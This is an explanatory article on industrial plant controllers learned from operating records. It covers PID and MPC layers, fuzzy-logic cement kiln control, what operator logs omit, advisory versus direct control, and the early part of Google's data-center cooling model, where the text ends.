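# Industrial plant controllers learned from operating records: what operators still understand, how faults are handled, and who can diagnose the controller

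## How a process plant is controlled, and what its records contain

Industrial plant controllers are the devices and programs that adjust valves, pumps, fans and burners to keep a plant producing. Refineries, chemical works, cement kilns and large cooling plants all use them. Operators run the plant from a control room and make the adjustments that the automatic equipment does not. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to move some of those adjustments into software, first by writing out the operators' own rules and more recently by training programs on a plant's logged data or in simulators built on such data. A program trained this way is called a learned controller. It is usually added to several layers of older automation, and its job is hard to understand without knowing what those layers do.

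### One vessel and its layers

Picture a steel drum, half full of liquid, between a reactor and a distillation column (a tall tower that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it). Liquid runs in from the reactor and out through a valve to the column. A gauge measures the level. The engineers have picked a target of 50%, the setpoint, and a PID loop holds the level near it. The loop compares the reading with the setpoint over and over, and sets the change in the valve's opening, u, by this formula:

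u = K × [ e + (1/Ti) ∫ e dt + Td × de/dt ]

Here e is the error, the gap between the reading and the setpoint. K sets how far the valve moves for a given error, Ti sets how fast a lasting error adds to that movement, and Td sets how much a quickly growing error adds. Engineers call the choice of these three numbers tuning. The level is the controlled variable, and the valve opening is the manipulated variable.

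The level in a drum like this one often shouldn't be held at exactly 50%, because the drum is there partly to absorb surges, and a loop that corrects every small change in level passes each surge straight on to the column. *Practice and Challenges in Chemical Process Control Applications in Japan* (Ogawa and Kano, 2008) gives a rule for setting the controller gain K so that the level can vary: K ≈ 0.645 × d / y, where d is the largest sudden change in flow and y is the largest swing in level that the engineers will accept. A 10% surge and a 20% allowance give K ≈ 0.32. Halving the allowance doubles K and makes the feed to the column less steady.

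Tuning directly affects how much manual work operators have to do. At one large Japanese monomer plant (monomers are the raw material of plastics), operators had slackened the control loops so far that any disturbance upset the process, and they had to keep changing setpoints and moving valves by hand. Engineers retuned 112 of the plant's 190 loops in 12 days, and the fluctuation of the controlled variables fell by 37% on average. So some of the manual work in a plant's records makes up for poor tuning and has little to do with operators' intuition about the process.

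The loops run inside a distributed control system (DCS), the computers that also show operators measurements and alarms. Ogawa and Kano count 5,006 loops in the 24 production units of Mitsubishi Chemical's Mizushima plant. Kano (2010), in *Recent Development of Process Control Technology through Industry-University Collaboration in Japan*, reports that more than 90% of loops across the process industry use PID control.

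Each loop corrects one measurement, but the drum, the column and the column's heaters all affect one another. Advanced process control (APC) sits above the loops and coordinates them. It is usually model predictive control (MPC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will behave, picks the sequence of moves with the best predicted result, makes the first move and calculates again. On a distillation column, an MPC typically holds the purity of the top and bottom products by changing the setpoints of two temperature loops. Some plants add a layer above this, real-time optimisation, which works out the most profitable operating point. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) describes the order, from top to bottom, as optimisation, MPC and PID.

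MPC also takes account of limits. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out that a PID loop can keep a reactor below its maximum temperature only indirectly, through careful tuning. An MPC includes the limit in its calculation. Steadier control then lets the plant run closer to the limit, which is the main source of financial gain. Mitsubishi Chemical's projects improved energy use and capacity by 3 to 5% on average. One skilled operator there, who had run a column at constant pressure for more than 20 years, told the engineers he was "speechless with surprise" when he saw the MPC lower the pressure and raise production.

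Two more layers, alarms and interlocks, deal with trouble. Suppose the drum has a high-level alarm at 80% and an interlock that shuts off the inflow at 90%, whatever the loop or the operator is doing. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* page, written by a former British safety inspector, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or deviation that requires a person to respond. Under that definition, a signal with no defined response should not be an alarm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats process control, alarms and protection as separate functions, but according to its *Control systems* guidance, the equipment behind them may be independent or may share parts, including sensors. If one gauge feeds the loop, the alarm and the interlock, one bad reading disables all three.

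### The adjustments left to people

*Fuzzy Supervisory Control* (Jantzen, 1998) follows the cement industry in defining the layer above the control loops as the coordination of their setpoints, which a human operator normally does. Model predictive control (MPC) has taken over much of this work. The remaining work tends to be awkward in one of a few ways.

Slow effects make some loops hard to control. When an operator adds heat at the bottom of a column, nothing may change at the top for some time (the dead time), and then the change arrives gradually. Ogawa and Kano use the ratio of dead time to the speed of the later response to measure how hard a loop is to control. When the dead time is long, an automatic controller keeps correcting an error that its earlier moves have already dealt with, whereas an operator can make one move and wait for its effect.

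Valves also interact. At a butadiene unit in ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, a system from the AI company Preferred Networks monitored 13 factors and adjusted 9 valves at the same time. Some changes in the feed go unmeasured because the sensor would cost too much or doesn't exist. Plants estimate some of these hidden quantities with soft sensors, which calculate them from measurable ones, and operators judge the rest from experience.

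A plant's goals can also conflict. Jantzen's list for a cement kiln has stable operation, good product, high output, complete combustion and low fuel use, and somebody has to rank them. At ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan, two valves on a distillation column stayed under manual control for this sort of reason. The liquid level had to stay steady to protect quality, and heating with steam cost money. Yokogawa (2023), the control-system maker that worked on the column, says in its announcement that the weather kept disturbing both and that the task was beyond PID and APC. Yokogawa is describing a problem its own product solved, but nobody disputes that people had been setting the valves.

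Everything above concerns a plant running steadily. Changing a plant's state takes a different kind of manual work. Japan Polychem's Kawasaki factory made 300 grades of plastic and switched grade about once a day. Yokogawa's *Improvement of Grade-Change Operation* reports that each switch took 100 to 200 manual adjustments before the factory bought software for it. Many plant owners regard starting up or shutting down a refinery as a craft. Operators also deal with failures, such as a valve that sticks. Some jobs stay manual because people do them well enough. Ogawa and Kano remark that most polymer plants have no quality problem while operators step in, so a costlier controller is hard to justify.

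### What the log holds

A plant's operating records are mostly long tables of timestamped numbers: measurements, setpoints, valve positions, alarms, and the changes that operators entered. For the drum, a stretch of log might show the level at 58%, an operator lowering the setpoint from 50% to 45% two minutes later, and the valve opening. It would not show why the operator lowered the setpoint. The numbers would be the same whether the reactor crew had phoned to warn of a surge or a colleague outside had heard the pump running rough and wanted a lower level before looking at it.

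Jantzen reprints a table from a 1972 textbook for kiln operators that lists conditions, the action to take in each, and the reason. When the oxygen and the temperature at the back of the kiln are both low, the operator should speed up the fan and then add fuel. The fan comes first because it raises the oxygen, which allows for the extra fuel. A log would record the condition and both actions but not the reason. When all is well, the operator should take no action, but keep watching and not get overconfident, none of which would appear in a log.

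The log also omits the actions an operator considered and rejected. Sellitto, Balugani and colleagues (2018), in *A Fuzzy Logic Control application to the Cement Industry*, describe an expert's knowledge as a mental store of possible actions and their expected consequences, built over years of manual control. The log records only the action taken and what followed. Smells, sounds, vibration and the look of a flame go unrecorded unless someone writes them down. Yokogawa, which sells software to replace handwritten records, says that they vary in quality and show only what people claim to have done.

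Recorded values can be wrong. *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* (Kano and Ogawa, 2009) describes a case in which a blocked sampling line makes an analyser give false readings, and engineers blame the software whose output doesn't match them.

### Four routes from operators to a controller

The oldest method is for engineers to interview operators or consult a manual, then write the rules into software. In cement kilns they used fuzzy logic, which lets a rule such as "if oxygen is low, cut the fuel slightly" apply to a greater or lesser degree. This method can preserve the reasons behind the rules, since a person stated each rule and another person can read it.

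Imitation learning uses operators' recorded moves, so engineers don't have to interview them. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the training data are pairs (x, u) of plant state and operator's move, and a neural network π learns to make π(x) as close as possible to u across the whole log. Engineers also train networks to copy an MPC that is slow to compute, because the copy runs much faster, though *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists only a few uses of such copies in hardware. NTT Communications, a Japanese telecoms company, and Yokogawa's services arm sell a product for chemical plants that copies human operators. According to NTT Communications' *AI Solution to Assist the Operations of Complex Chemical Plants*, they first tried to model the reactor from operating data, but failed because the processes inside it were too complex. They then modelled the operators instead,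 and put the result on sale in April 2022 as an aid to manual operation. The company concedes that a copy of human work will struggle to beat it. A cloned controller also does worse in states that the demonstrations never covered. In *Industrial Plant Automation with Behavioral Cloning and Its Calibration* (2025), Katashima, Mizuno and colleagues at the same company reproduced this problem in a simulated reactor and proposed adding a simple feedback correction. The Mitsubishi operator who ran at constant pressure for 20 years suggests a further limit, since a network trained on his log would have learned to do the same.

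A third method models the plant without modelling the operators' judgement. Engineers fit a function to the log that predicts an outcome, such as energy use, from the current state and the settings. An optimiser then searches for the settings with the best prediction. The operators' past moves still matter, as unplanned experiments that show how the plant responds. A serious difficulty is that if the operators always did the same thing, the log contains little information about how the plant responds to anything else. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, warn that a model fitted to data may not hold far beyond its training conditions. The search makes this worse because it favours unusually good predictions, which can come from the model's errors.

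Reinforcement learning in a simulator avoids experiments on the real plant. The designers build a simulated plant, define a reward, and let a program try thousands of moves until its score stops improving. The Yokkaichi controller was trained this way. The program can practise in conditions in which the real column has never operated, though only as well as the simulator represents them. The reward formula also sets how much steam a steadier level is worth, a trade-off that operators used to make by judgement. The learned part need not replace all the controls below it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) covers many designs that keep the PID loop and learn only how to tune it.

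The best-known deployments, including Google's data centers and the Yokkaichi column, use either a fitted model with a search or reinforcement learning in a simulator. A controller "learned from operator records" has therefore rarely copied the operators, and it may use a strategy that none of them ever used.

### Three questions, in advisory mode and in direct control

Three questions matter for every deployment: what the operators still understand, how the plant handles anomalies, and who can find out why the controller acted as it did. The answers depend heavily on whether the software runs in advisory mode, where a person decides whether to enter its recommended settings, or in direct control, where it sends the settings to the plant automatically.

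In advisory mode, an operator still has to read each recommendation and enter it. A leaflet from NTT Communications (2022) describes an imitation product that shows the operator the recommended value and the factors behind it, then leaves the decision to the operator. Operators may keep weighing the advice, or they may end up entering whatever appears. Under direct control they no longer enter values, so they lose that practice. If Sellitto and colleagues are right that operators' knowledge comes from years of manual control, new operators have no obvious way to acquire it.

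If the drum's gauge drifts and reads 45% when the true level is 65%, the software responds by closing the outlet valve. In advisory mode it only proposes this, and an operator who has noticed the column running short of feed may refuse. In direct control the valve closes, and the level climbs until a person, a second gauge or an interlock stops it. Someone must then run the drum on the fallback, the form of control that takes over when the learned controller is off. This is close to the ordinary job of an operator in advisory mode, but after a year of direct control an operator may not have done it in that time.

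Diagnosing a controller was hard even before controllers were learned from data. Troubleshooting a model predictive controller (MPC) means spotting odd behaviour in the data, working out the state of the controller and its limits, and tracing the cause. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* calls this a non-trivial task even for experienced engineers and operators. Of the 305 MPC applications in Kano and Ogawa's 2009 survey of Japanese companies, 94% came from vendors. The maintenance problems the companies named most often were passing on engineering know-how (44% of answers) and responding when performance declines (33%). A neural network gives engineers much less to check than an MPC, which contains a model of the process that they can check piece by piece.

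Advisory mode makes decisions easier to investigate because it produces two numbers for each one, the recommended value and the one the operator entered. NTT Communications' leaflet lists a display of the gap between them. A gap shows that the operator disagreed with the recommendation, and an investigator can often still ask that person about it. Direct control produces only one number, and to explain it an investigator needs the inputs the software received, the version that was running and the objective its designers gave it. The vendor may hold some or all of these.

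## Cement kilns: operators' rules written as fuzzy logic

Cement makers were among the first to control a large process with operators' written rules, so kilns give a fair idea of how much of an operator's understanding can be written down.

### Why kilns stayed in manual control

A rotary kiln is a long, slightly tilted steel tube that turns once or twice a minute. Ground limestone and clay enter at the upper end, known as the back end, and take three to four hours to travel down to a burner at the lower end. A fan draws the hot gas up the tube. In the burning zone, near the burner, the material reaches about 1,500°C, partly melts and forms clinker, the hard nodules that a mill later grinds into cement.

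According to *Kiln control*, a web page on the history of kiln operation, the operator has four controls: rotation speed, feed rate, fuel rate and draught (the flow of air that the fan pulls through the kiln). Plants usually tie the feed to the speed to keep the bed of material at the same depth, which leaves three independent controls. The operator uses them to hold steady the temperature of the burning zone, the temperature of the gas at the back end, and the oxygen in that gas, which shows whether the fuel is burning efficiently.

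Kilns are hard to control by computer, partly because nobody can measure the temperature of the burning zone well. An optical instrument pointed into the kiln can't separate the clinker from the flame, the steel shell and the flying dust. A laboratory test of the clinker gives a reliable answer, but too late to help. Gas readings were also a problem. *Kiln Control* (1980), a seminar paper published by UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, reports that accurate gas analysers existed, but that conditions at the kiln inlet made it hard to get a sample to them. Its author was an engineer at F.L. Smidth, a Danish supplier of cement plants.

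The kiln also needs constant adjustment because nobody can keep its inputs steady enough. *Kiln control* estimates that, at a constant fuel rate, the feed would have to stay within 0.25% to give clinker of normal consistency. A belt weigher in good condition achieves about 3%. The heat content of the coal also varies, and no feeder corrects for that.

From the mid-1960s, engineers tried to control kilns by computer, combining mathematical models of the kiln with control theory. *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up* (Ostergaard and Gadeberg, 1990), a patent owned by F.L. Smidth, calls the results "rather disappointing" and says none of these systems reached the market. *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* (Järvensivu, Saari and Jämsä-Jounela, 2001) explains that the physical models simulated kilns fairly well but were not accurate enough to control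 one. It also mentions that at the end of the 1970s a Finnish pulp mill ran its lime kiln, a close relative of the cement kiln, with a commercial system based on simpler empirical models. So the textbook chapter *Fuzzy control* goes a little too far in claiming that kilns "defied automatic control" until fuzzy logic arrived.

### How operators judged a kiln

Operators managed by combining several poor signs, which UNIDO's 1980 paper describes. They watched the clinker, directly or on a screen, to see whether it slid jerkily as a solid cake or turned over steadily. They also followed the torque of the kiln drive, which rises as the burning zone heats up because hotter material is stickier and climbs higher up the wall. They went by the trend of the torque more than its value. A thermocouple near the tip of the burner helped, but its reading lagged by 10 to 20 minutes. Plants commonly weighed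 a litre of sieved clinker every hour, because well-burnt clinker is denser. Health authorities, especially in Japan and the United States, had asked many plants to analyse the nitrogen oxides in their chimneys, and operators there found that the readings gave very early warning of changes in the burning zone.

Each of these signs has exceptions. A falling torque normally means the zone is cooling, but a fast fall can mean the zone is so hot that the charge has melted. When part of the coating on the kiln's brick lining breaks off, the operator has to ignore the torque until a new coating has settled. In dusty kilns, a litre of clinker can be light even when the clinker is overburnt.

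After judging the kiln's condition, the operator could do nothing, change the speed and let the feed follow, or leave the speed alone and change the fuel and the draught. Two competent operators might choose differently, and many were also cautious. The engineering company ABB, which sells kiln software, argues that operators tend to run kilns hotter than the optimum because kilns are hard to measure, and that this wastes fuel.

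### The rule book

The 1972 textbook for kiln operators, Peray and Waddell's *The Rotary Cement Kiln*, reduced much of this to its table of conditions, actions and reasons. Each of the three conditions can be low, OK or high, which makes 27 combinations, and the table prescribes a response to each. Jantzen reprints five of them, all with the burning zone at the right temperature:

| Case | Oxygen | Back-end temperature | Action | Reason |
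|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Low | Low | Speed up the fan, then add fuel | The fan heats the back end and raises the oxygen that the extra fuel will need; the fuel keeps the burning zone hot |
| 11 | Low | OK | Cut the fuel slightly | To raise the oxygen |
| 12 | Low | High | Cut the fuel, then slow the fan | Less fuel raises the oxygen, so that the fan can slow down; the slower fan cools the back end and keeps the burning zone hot |
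| 13 | OK | Low | Speed up the fan, then add fuel | The fan heats the back end; the fuel keeps the burning zone hot |
| 14 | OK | OK | None, but keep watching | – |

Oxygen is low in the first three cases, but the operator should add fuel in case 10 and cut it in cases 11 and 12. Someone who had memorised only the actions, without the last column, might mistake this difference for a misprint.

The table leaves out much of what the operators knew, including the look of the clinker, trends, and the exceptions about torque. The reader also has to judge how large an adjustment "slightly" means.

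### From words to a fuel setting

Fuzzy logic gave engineers a way to turn "low" and "slightly" into numbers. In the 1960s Lotfi Zadeh developed a theory of sets to which a thing can partly belong. According to the survey *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, his papers prompted Ebrahim Mamdani to try fuzzy rules on real equipment, and in 1974 Assilian and Mamdani published their experiments with a small steam engine. Holmblad and Østergaard at F.L. Smidth combined Mamdani's method with the kiln rules in Peray and Waddell. According to Jantzen, the result was the first high-level control strategy based on fuzzy logic for an industrial process. The first trials on a cement kiln took place in 1978, and F.L. Smidth began selling the system in 1980.

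In fuzzy logic, a condition holds to a degree between 0 and 1, and a reading can be partly low and partly OK at the same time. In an example from Ostergaard and Gadeberg, the normal reading is 1.6%, and a reading of 1.21% counts as low to degree 0.42 and as OK to degree 0.99.

To illustrate the rules above, suppose that the burning zone is fully OK (1.0), the oxygen is low to degree 0.7 and OK to degree 0.3, and the back-end temperature is low to degree 0.6 and OK to degree 0.4. Four of the cases apply in part. The strength of each case is the smallest degree among its three conditions, on the principle that a rule fits only as well as its worst-fitting condition. The fuel moves are in arbitrary units.

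| Case | Burning zone, oxygen, back end | Strength | Fuel move | Strength × move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 | +2 | +1.2 |
| 11 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 13 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.3 | +2 | +0.6 |
| 14 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1.6 | | +1.4 |

The controller divides the sum of the last column by the sum of the strengths, 1.4 / 1.6, and raises the fuel by 0.875 units. Under ordinary logic, only one case would apply. With the back-end temperature just below the boundary, case 10 would add 2 units, and after a tiny rise, case 11 would remove 1 unit. The weighted average changes gradually between these two adjustments.

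F.L. Smidth did the arithmetic slightly differently. In its 1980 example, the computer uses two inputs, free lime (unreacted lime, a sign of underburnt clinker) and the trend of the torque, which give nine situations, each with its own rule. The free lime is high to degree 0.85, and the torque is steady to degree 0.75 and falling to degree 0.08. The computer adds up the weighted contributions of all nine rules, mainly +113 and +24 litres an hour, and raises the fuel oil by 148 litres an hour. It reads the instruments every 10 seconds but assesses the situation only every 10 minutes. In the patent, the program instead finds the middle of an area under overlapping curves, and an oxygen reading of 1.21% leads it to cut the coal by 0.105 tonnes an hour. An engineer can reproduce the answer by hand in every version.

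### What the plants gained

The engineer who described the system in 1980 wrote that the computer was certainly no better than an experienced operator but could take over much of the dull routine work. By the 1988 patent application, F.L. Smidth had installed the system on many kilns, and Ostergaard and Gadeberg report that it usually controlled them 85 to 90% of the time.

Oregon Portland Cement, an early user, installed a fuzzy controller on its 1,500-ton-a-day kiln at Durkee in March and April 1982. Sheridan and Skjøth (1984), in *Automatic Kiln Control at Oregon Portland Cement Company's Durkee Plant*, describe a design that held the kiln's speed and feed constant and adjusted only the fan and the coal feeder. It used the nitric oxide level in the exhaust gas to monitor the burning zone, because the company had found that this level tracked the weight of a litre of clinker. Fuel use fell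 by about 3 to 4%. There were also signs of a saving in lining bricks, perhaps as much as 50%, though six months is a short time to judge lining wear.

Other plants reported gains of similar size. King (1992), *Expert supervision and control of a large-scale plant*, reports that a fuzzy system that had run a cement kiln and its cooler since 1985 improved output and energy use by 4 to 5% compared with manual control. At a ferronickel plant in Larymna, Greece, Pouliezos, Papadimitriou and Tselentis compared manual operation of a rotary kiln with control by F.L. Smidth's system. They worked at a university, not for F.L. Smidth, and their preliminary results showed energy savings large enough to pay for the system in about 1.2 years.

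Britain had a rival product, LINKman, an expert system (a program that applies a stored set of if-then rules) that grew out of work at the cement company Blue Circle and was later taken over by ABB. P2 InfoHouse's *Pollution and waste reduction by improved process control* describes its use at Semen Cibinong, a company near Jakarta with two kilns of 2,000 tons a day each. LINKman monitored the nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and oxygen in the gas, a temperature in the preheater and the power needed to turn the kiln, and it set the feed, speed, fuel and fan. Capacity rose by 9%, fuel use fell by 3%, and the plant made 40% less off-specification material. The $375,000 investment saved about $350,000 a year in fuel and power. Grist (1991), in *The practical application of rule and knowledge based system techniques*, counted 23 plants using LINKman, and Haspel (1992), in *ABB‐LINKMAN CLASSIC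 CONTROLS CEMENT KILN LIKE AN EXPERT*, counted 42. Process Engineering's *Cementing success* (2004) reported that the product and its successor had reached more than 170 kilns.

Most of these figures come from the companies that sold or bought the systems, and they compare a kiln with its own past performance. The controller was also often installed along with new instruments. P2 InfoHouse credits LINKman's success partly to a reliable, sensitive analyser for nitrogen oxides, and an operator with the same analyser might have done better too. Even so, gains of 3 to 5% are believable, because a program no better than a good operator can raise the average by running every shift roughly as the best shift would. Sheridan and Skjøth point out that the computer's decisions were more consistent and depended less on each operator's philosophy.

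### Conflicting goals and cold starts

In the second generation of F.L. Smidth's controller, engineers ranked the kiln's conflicting goals explicitly. Each goal has its own block of rules and a deviation e between −1 and 1, where 0 means that the process has met the goal. From the deviation the program calculates a weight:

w = 1 − |e|

The controller then multiplies the moves that serve a lower goal by the weights of all the goals ranked above it. Suppose, again for illustration, that stability ranks first with e = 0.2, clinker quality second with e = 0.5, and fuel economy last. The weights of the first two are 0.8 and 0.5. If the rules for fuel economy prescribe a cut of 100 litres an hour, the controller cuts 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 litres an hour. If the kiln becomes completely unstable, the first weight drops to 0 and the controller sensibly stops trying to save fuel. An engineer who asks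 why the fuel fell by only 40 litres an hour therefore has to check the goals ranked above fuel economy as well as the fuel rules.

Start-up took longer to automate. Until the late 1980s operators brought the kiln up by hand and switched the controller on at 70 to 100% of normal load. Ostergaard and Gadeberg describe start-up as a considerable risk to the kiln that needs a lot of the operator's attention, and their patent covers a second set of rules for it. The program estimates how much the kiln has cooled based on how long its temperatures have been below set values. It then picks a starting figure for the heat to use per kilogram of clinker, from 1,100 kilocalories after a very short stop to 1,500 after three hours or more. It lowers this figure linearly to the kiln's normal value while raising feed, speed, fuel and air together. On the kiln where they tried it, this let the controller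 take over at 30 to 35% of load, but it required about 50% more program lines. Operators still handled the preheating beforehand, which can last up to 30 hours after a long stop.

### Rules taken from the log

Writing rules down requires a cooperative expert, and experts don't always follow published recommendations. *A comparison of expert system and human operator performance* (1990) tested this on a working kiln. The researchers built five versions of an advisory program from Peray and Waddell's rules and their own observations of the operators. They ran each version on data the plant had already logged and used statistical tests to find which one gave advice closest to what the operators had done. This also identified the techniques the operators used in practice. A close match doesn't show that the advice is good, because the program may reproduce the operators' bad habits.

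Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, had already gone a step further and let the data write the rules. In their method the "if" part of a rule stays fuzzy, but the "then" part is a linear formula, and a program chooses the numbers in it to fit recorded inputs and outputs. An illustrative pair of rules for a kiln might be:

- if oxygen is low, change in coal = 0.5 × (oxygen − 1.6)
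- if oxygen is OK, change in coal = 0.1 × (oxygen − 1.6)

At 1.2% oxygen, the formula for low oxygen gives −0.20 tonnes an hour and the formula for OK oxygen gives −0.04. If that reading is low to degree 0.7 and OK to degree 0.3, the weighted result is a cut of 0.152 tonnes an hour. The method was applied to a water-cleaning process and a steel converter (a vessel for refining molten iron).

The method models the plant if the recorded outputs are the plant's responses, and copies the operator if they are an operator's moves, much as behaviour cloning does with a neural network. An engineer can still read such a rule, but nobody stated the 0.5, so there is no one to ask why it isn't 0.3. It may reflect good judgement or a badly tuned loop that the operators had to work around.

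At the Wisaforest pulp mill in western Finland, engineers came to combine operators' knowledge with plant data to control a kiln. The kiln's first fuzzy controller, in 1993, was based on interviews with operators. Järvensivu and colleagues later built a system for the kiln in which models fitted to a large amount of plant data handle changes in production rate. Fuzzy-style rules make small corrections for everything the models miss, and a third module takes over when the kiln goes beyond preset limits. The program checks that each new setpoint is within an acceptable range before sending it to the control system.

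### The black box of 2001 and the return to rules

The German company Powitec went much further in 2001, with a controller that used machine learning and a predictive model that adapted as it ran. A camera watched the burner flame, and the software predicted the free lime in the clinker while the kiln was running. Schmidt and Geibel, in *High-level control in cement production*, call it the first comprehensive black-box controller (one whose inner workings people can't inspect) to run a rotary kiln for more than 24 hours without anyone intervening. The cement makers Leube in Austria and Märker in Germany were early users, and several larger suppliers soon offered similar products.

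In 2020, Schmidt and Geibel claimed that many companies had since gone back to fuzzy rules because the plant keeps changing. Linings and grinding parts wear out, the quarry yields different stone, and the fuel changes, so a model fitted to last month's kiln is inaccurate for this month's. Schmidt writes in *Bringing The Best Of Both* that models fed with drifting signals may work for some days and then lose performance permanently. Engineers can retrain a neural network to adapt to the changes, but he and Geibel consider frequent retraining impractical for many manufacturing processes.

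Both men worked for KIMA Process Control, which had sold nearly 200 rule-based systems, mostly for cement mills, and they name no company that made the switch back. Their claims about kilns are easier to accept, because Järvensivu and colleagues, who had no such product to sell, also found that a kiln's characteristics may change during a long run and that some of its measurements are unreliable. Summerbell, Barlow and Cullen (2016), in *Potential reduction of carbon emissions by performance improvement*, analysed production data from a British kiln and found that the carbon dioxide its fuel gave off per tonne of clinker varied widely from day to day. Airflow and the type of fuel explained most of the variation, so a model trained on one mix of fuels would soon have been used with another. However, the study did not test any controller, and a plant chooses its fuel and much of its airflow,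 so not all of this variation is the kind of drift KIMA meant.

The evidence for an industry-wide return to rules is weaker. Golden Bay Cement in New Zealand put a predictive model on one of its cement mills because its expert system could not deliver the results the company needed. According to Process Engineering, throughput rose by 3% and the variation in the ground product halved. The plant used the new software for advice at first, then let it control the mill directly. ABB combined LINKman's rules with neural networks, fuzzy control and MPC in the successor product. KIMA's own systems also use predictive models as soft sensors, but use rules to choose the control moves. Combining rules with other methods seems to have been the common outcome, at least up to 2020.

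Wear affects rules too, because the numbers that define low, OK and high oxygen or torque go out of date as the kiln changes. An engineer who knows the kiln can move a boundary from 1.6% to 1.8% in a minute and predict the effect, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

### What a readable rule leaves out

Suppose a shift engineer wants to know why the controller in the worked example increased the fuel last night when the oxygen was already low. The engineer can find out in a few minutes, without calling the vendor, by looking up the readings and working out the strengths of the four rules. Case 10 outweighed the others because the back end was cold.

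It is harder to establish whether the extra fuel was a good idea. Case 10 is safe only if the fan speeds up first. If the fan is already at full speed, or its damper has jammed, the first half of the rule has no effect, but the second half still adds fuel to a kiln that is short of air. Someone who had read Peray and Waddell's last column would not add the fuel, but a program that contains only conditions and actions would, unless its designers had written another rule for the jammed damper.

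Later rule tables often give no reasons for their rules. *Fuzzy Logic Controller as Modeling Tool for the Burning Process* (Osofisan and Esara, 2006) takes its rules from one operator with 15 years at a Nigerian cement plant and prints them as three grids of 25 cells each, for feed, fuel and speed. In the row for a normal back-end temperature, the feed setting goes from very low to low to normal as the burning zone gets hotter, then back to low, then to very high. A reader can't tell from the grid whether that dip reflects the operator's experience or a typing error. Osofisan and Esara tested the controller only in simulation. They concluded from its curves that the plant could save fuel by holding the burning zone at 2,000°C, which is about 500°C hotter than clinker needs.

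Writing operators' rules as fuzzy logic also loses the exceptions. The 1980 example uses the torque trend as one of its two signs and treats falling torque as a reason to add fuel. According to the same paper, a fast fall can mean a molten charge, but none of the nine rules covers that case.

### Operators, upsets and repairs

Operators should find rules in their own words easy to follow, and F.L. Smidth's design let them choose between manual and automatic control. Jantzen notes that this choice could create conflicts, and that good technical projects fail if the people who will use the system have no part in them. But operators see only what the supplier puts on the screen. Schmidt and Geibel say a key advantage of KIMA's mill controller is that operators need to see little of it beyond an on/off switch. At a cement works in Dunkirk, the same product runs a grinding mill with nobody on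 site from Friday afternoon to Monday morning, and the operations manager says that running for long without the controller would be hard. A mill is simpler than a kiln, but the same probably applies to kilns, where operators may never read the control logic even if it is easy to understand. The "dull routine work" that the computer took over in 1980 had also taught operators what a normal kiln looks like.

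In an upset, these controllers respond only in ways that someone has planned for. Their goals are ranked with stability first, and the limit module at Wisaforest steps in when a reading goes too far. Jantzen describes another safeguard, used in the automated shutdown of a distillation column, where a separate supervisory program compares signals with one another. If a valve should have closed but the flow meter still shows a flow, the program warns the operator. Kilns need checks like this because the rules don't test whether a reading is correct. If air leaks into the sampling line, the analyser shows more oxygen than the kiln has, so the controller fails to cut the fuel and carbon monoxide builds up in the gas. UNIDO's *The cement industry and possibilities for the application of automatic control* (1981) advised a Chinese plant to put a carbon monoxide meter ahead of its electrostatic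 dust collector, mainly to prevent explosions. The meter protects the plant whether a person or a program sets the fuel. When the controller can't handle an upset, the operator takes over. In F.L. Smidth's early systems, operators still ran the kiln 10 to 15% of the time, which kept them in practice.

Written rules work best for diagnosis. A site engineer can trace any decision from the readings and the rule list, which would not have been possible with the black box of 2001. Changing the rules is harder. In F.L. Smidth's controller they were written in the company's own programming language, and in the second generation every goal had its own settings for move size, input scaling and timing. Some suppliers' specialists visited regularly to keep such systems working, and a number of plants lost their expert systems when their owners sold the plants.

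## Google's data centers: from advice to direct control

Engineers built Google's cooling controller from the data centers' logs rather than from written rules. Between 2014 and 2018, the company moved from a model that people consulted to software that controls the equipment directly.

The computer servers that fill a data center turn their electricity into heat. Air carries the heat from the servers to a circuit of water, which passes it to a second circuit, and cooling towers or large fans release it outdoors. In warm weather, refrigeration machines called chillers help. Someone has to decide how many towers, pumps and chillers to run, how fast to run them and how cold the water should be. Google judges the result by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by the computers. At a PUE of 1.12, cooling and other overheads use 12 units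 of energy for every 100 the computers use.

### The 2014 model

Google's average PUE fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, but the gains were shrinking. Jim Gao, an engineer on the data center team, started modelling the cooling plant in the time Google sets aside for side projects, according to *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014). In Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*, Joe Kava, who was in charge of Google's data centers, explains that people find it difficult to see how all the variables interact.

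In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, Gao describes a neural network that predicts PUE from 19 inputs, including the server load, the number of towers, pumps and chillers running, pump speeds, water temperature setpoints, and weather conditions such as wind direction. He trained and tested it on 184,435 samples taken five minutes apart, about two years of operation, and its predictions were off by 0.004 on average.

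That error is probably an underestimate, because Gao shuffled the samples before setting 30% aside for checking and testing. Most test samples therefore had a nearly identical sample in the training set, taken five minutes earlier or later. The network would likely do worse on a day unlike any in the log. Gao found larger errors at PUEs above 1.14, where he had little data.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely connecting the accuracy of a prediction to the energy it saves. Gao did so in a small way. His model predicted that warming the water to the server floor by 3°F would lower the PUE by about 0.005. Google ran one site at the warmer temperature for three weeks and compared the results with a year and a half at the old temperature, under similar weather and server load. The PUE fell by about the predicted amount whenever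 the towers ran without chillers.

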